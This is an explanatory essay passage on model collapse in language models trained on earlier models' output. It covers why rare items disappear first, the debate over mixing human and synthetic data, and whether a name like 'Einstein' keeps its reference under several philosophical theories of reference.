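Rephrasing and filtering both let human text or human judgement influence what a model learns. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues studied models trained indiscriminately on text from earlier models. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), rare events from the original data disappeared and the models' behaviour became much narrower, a result known as *model collapse*.

A simple calculation shows why rare things go first. Suppose a name occurs in one sentence out of 1,000, and a model that reproduces this frequency exactly writes 1,000 sentences for its successor. The chance that none of them contains the name is

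0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If the successor learns only from these sentences and can produce only names it has seen, a name missing from them is lost permanently. A name that occurs in one sentence out of ten would almost certainly survive, because the chance of its missing all 1,000 sentences is 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁶. Real language models can give some probability to words they haven't seen in a particular corpus, so a missing name could reappear. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes a similar result for bell-shaped distributions. If each generation estimates the curve from the previous generation's samples, its width eventually shrinks to zero.

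According to *Technohybridism* (2026), Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that models can avoid collapse if synthetic data accumulates alongside the human data instead of replacing it. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* cites a simple statistical model that supports this, but also work that found collapse in mixtures of human and synthetic data. Other researchers argue that accumulation only delays collapse and that each generation may need fresh human data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports a proof that a high enough share of real data is critical for stable training. Some of the disagreement may be about terminology, since *Context Collapse* notes that researchers use "collapse" for several different kinds of failure.

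The original result is therefore a poor guide to how developers train models now. *Model Collapse* (2026) says that researchers have observed the effect mainly in experiments. The best proportions of synthetic text in the pre-training studies don't settle the matter either, because those studies tested only one round of generation. *Technohybridism* points out that generated text also spreads through society, where people and institutions select some of it before it becomes training data. That selection could pass on a link to the world, but only for claims that somebody checks.

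### Wrong about Einstein or about nobody?

Suppose each model in a chain trains only on the previous model's text, and the tenth model says that Einstein was a Norwegian painter. Accuracy has fallen, but on Kripke's theory this is no evidence that reference has been lost, because people with hardly any true beliefs about Einstein can still refer to him. If each model continued the previous one's use of the name, as Koch's account requires, the name still refers to Einstein, and the tenth model has said something false about him.

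Reference would be lost if the name disappeared, or if the output broke down into repeated fragments that no longer continued anyone's use of a word. Reference could also become ambiguous. If later models began to use "Bohr" in sentences that came from texts about Max Born, the name would have histories leading to two physicists, and those histories might not determine which one a given sentence was about.

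Reference is easier to lose on an account that requires information. By the tenth generation, the model's answers about Einstein's career might be the same whatever Einstein had done, and Coelho Mollo and Millière's informational condition would then fail for those answers. But inaccurate answers can still carry information. A model that reliably named each country's second-largest city as its capital would usually be wrong, yet its answers would depend on facts about cities. On Millikan's theory, a state may even keep its function after it has stopped carrying the information. Whether this applies to a series of models depends on whether training each model on the previous one's text counts as reproducing the previous model's states.

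Functional-role theories based only on what is inside the model give another result. If a name refers to whoever best fits the model's information, a large enough change in that information changes who the name refers to. The tenth model's "Einstein" might refer to an actual Norwegian painter, and a sentence that seems false of the physicist could be true of the painter.

On a causal-chain theory, models trained on the chance corpus could be accurate without referring to anything. If all the corpus's sentences happened to match the facts, a series of models could reproduce them perfectly for ten generations, and the last model would score as well as the first on a test of general knowledge.

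Mixing human text back into the training data can help with both accuracy and reference, but the amounts needed may be very different. Each generation may need a large share of human text to keep a model accurate about thousands of subjects. On Koch's account, a few human-written pages that use the name "Einstein" might be enough to reconnect it to Einstein, even if the model still got almost everything about him wrong.
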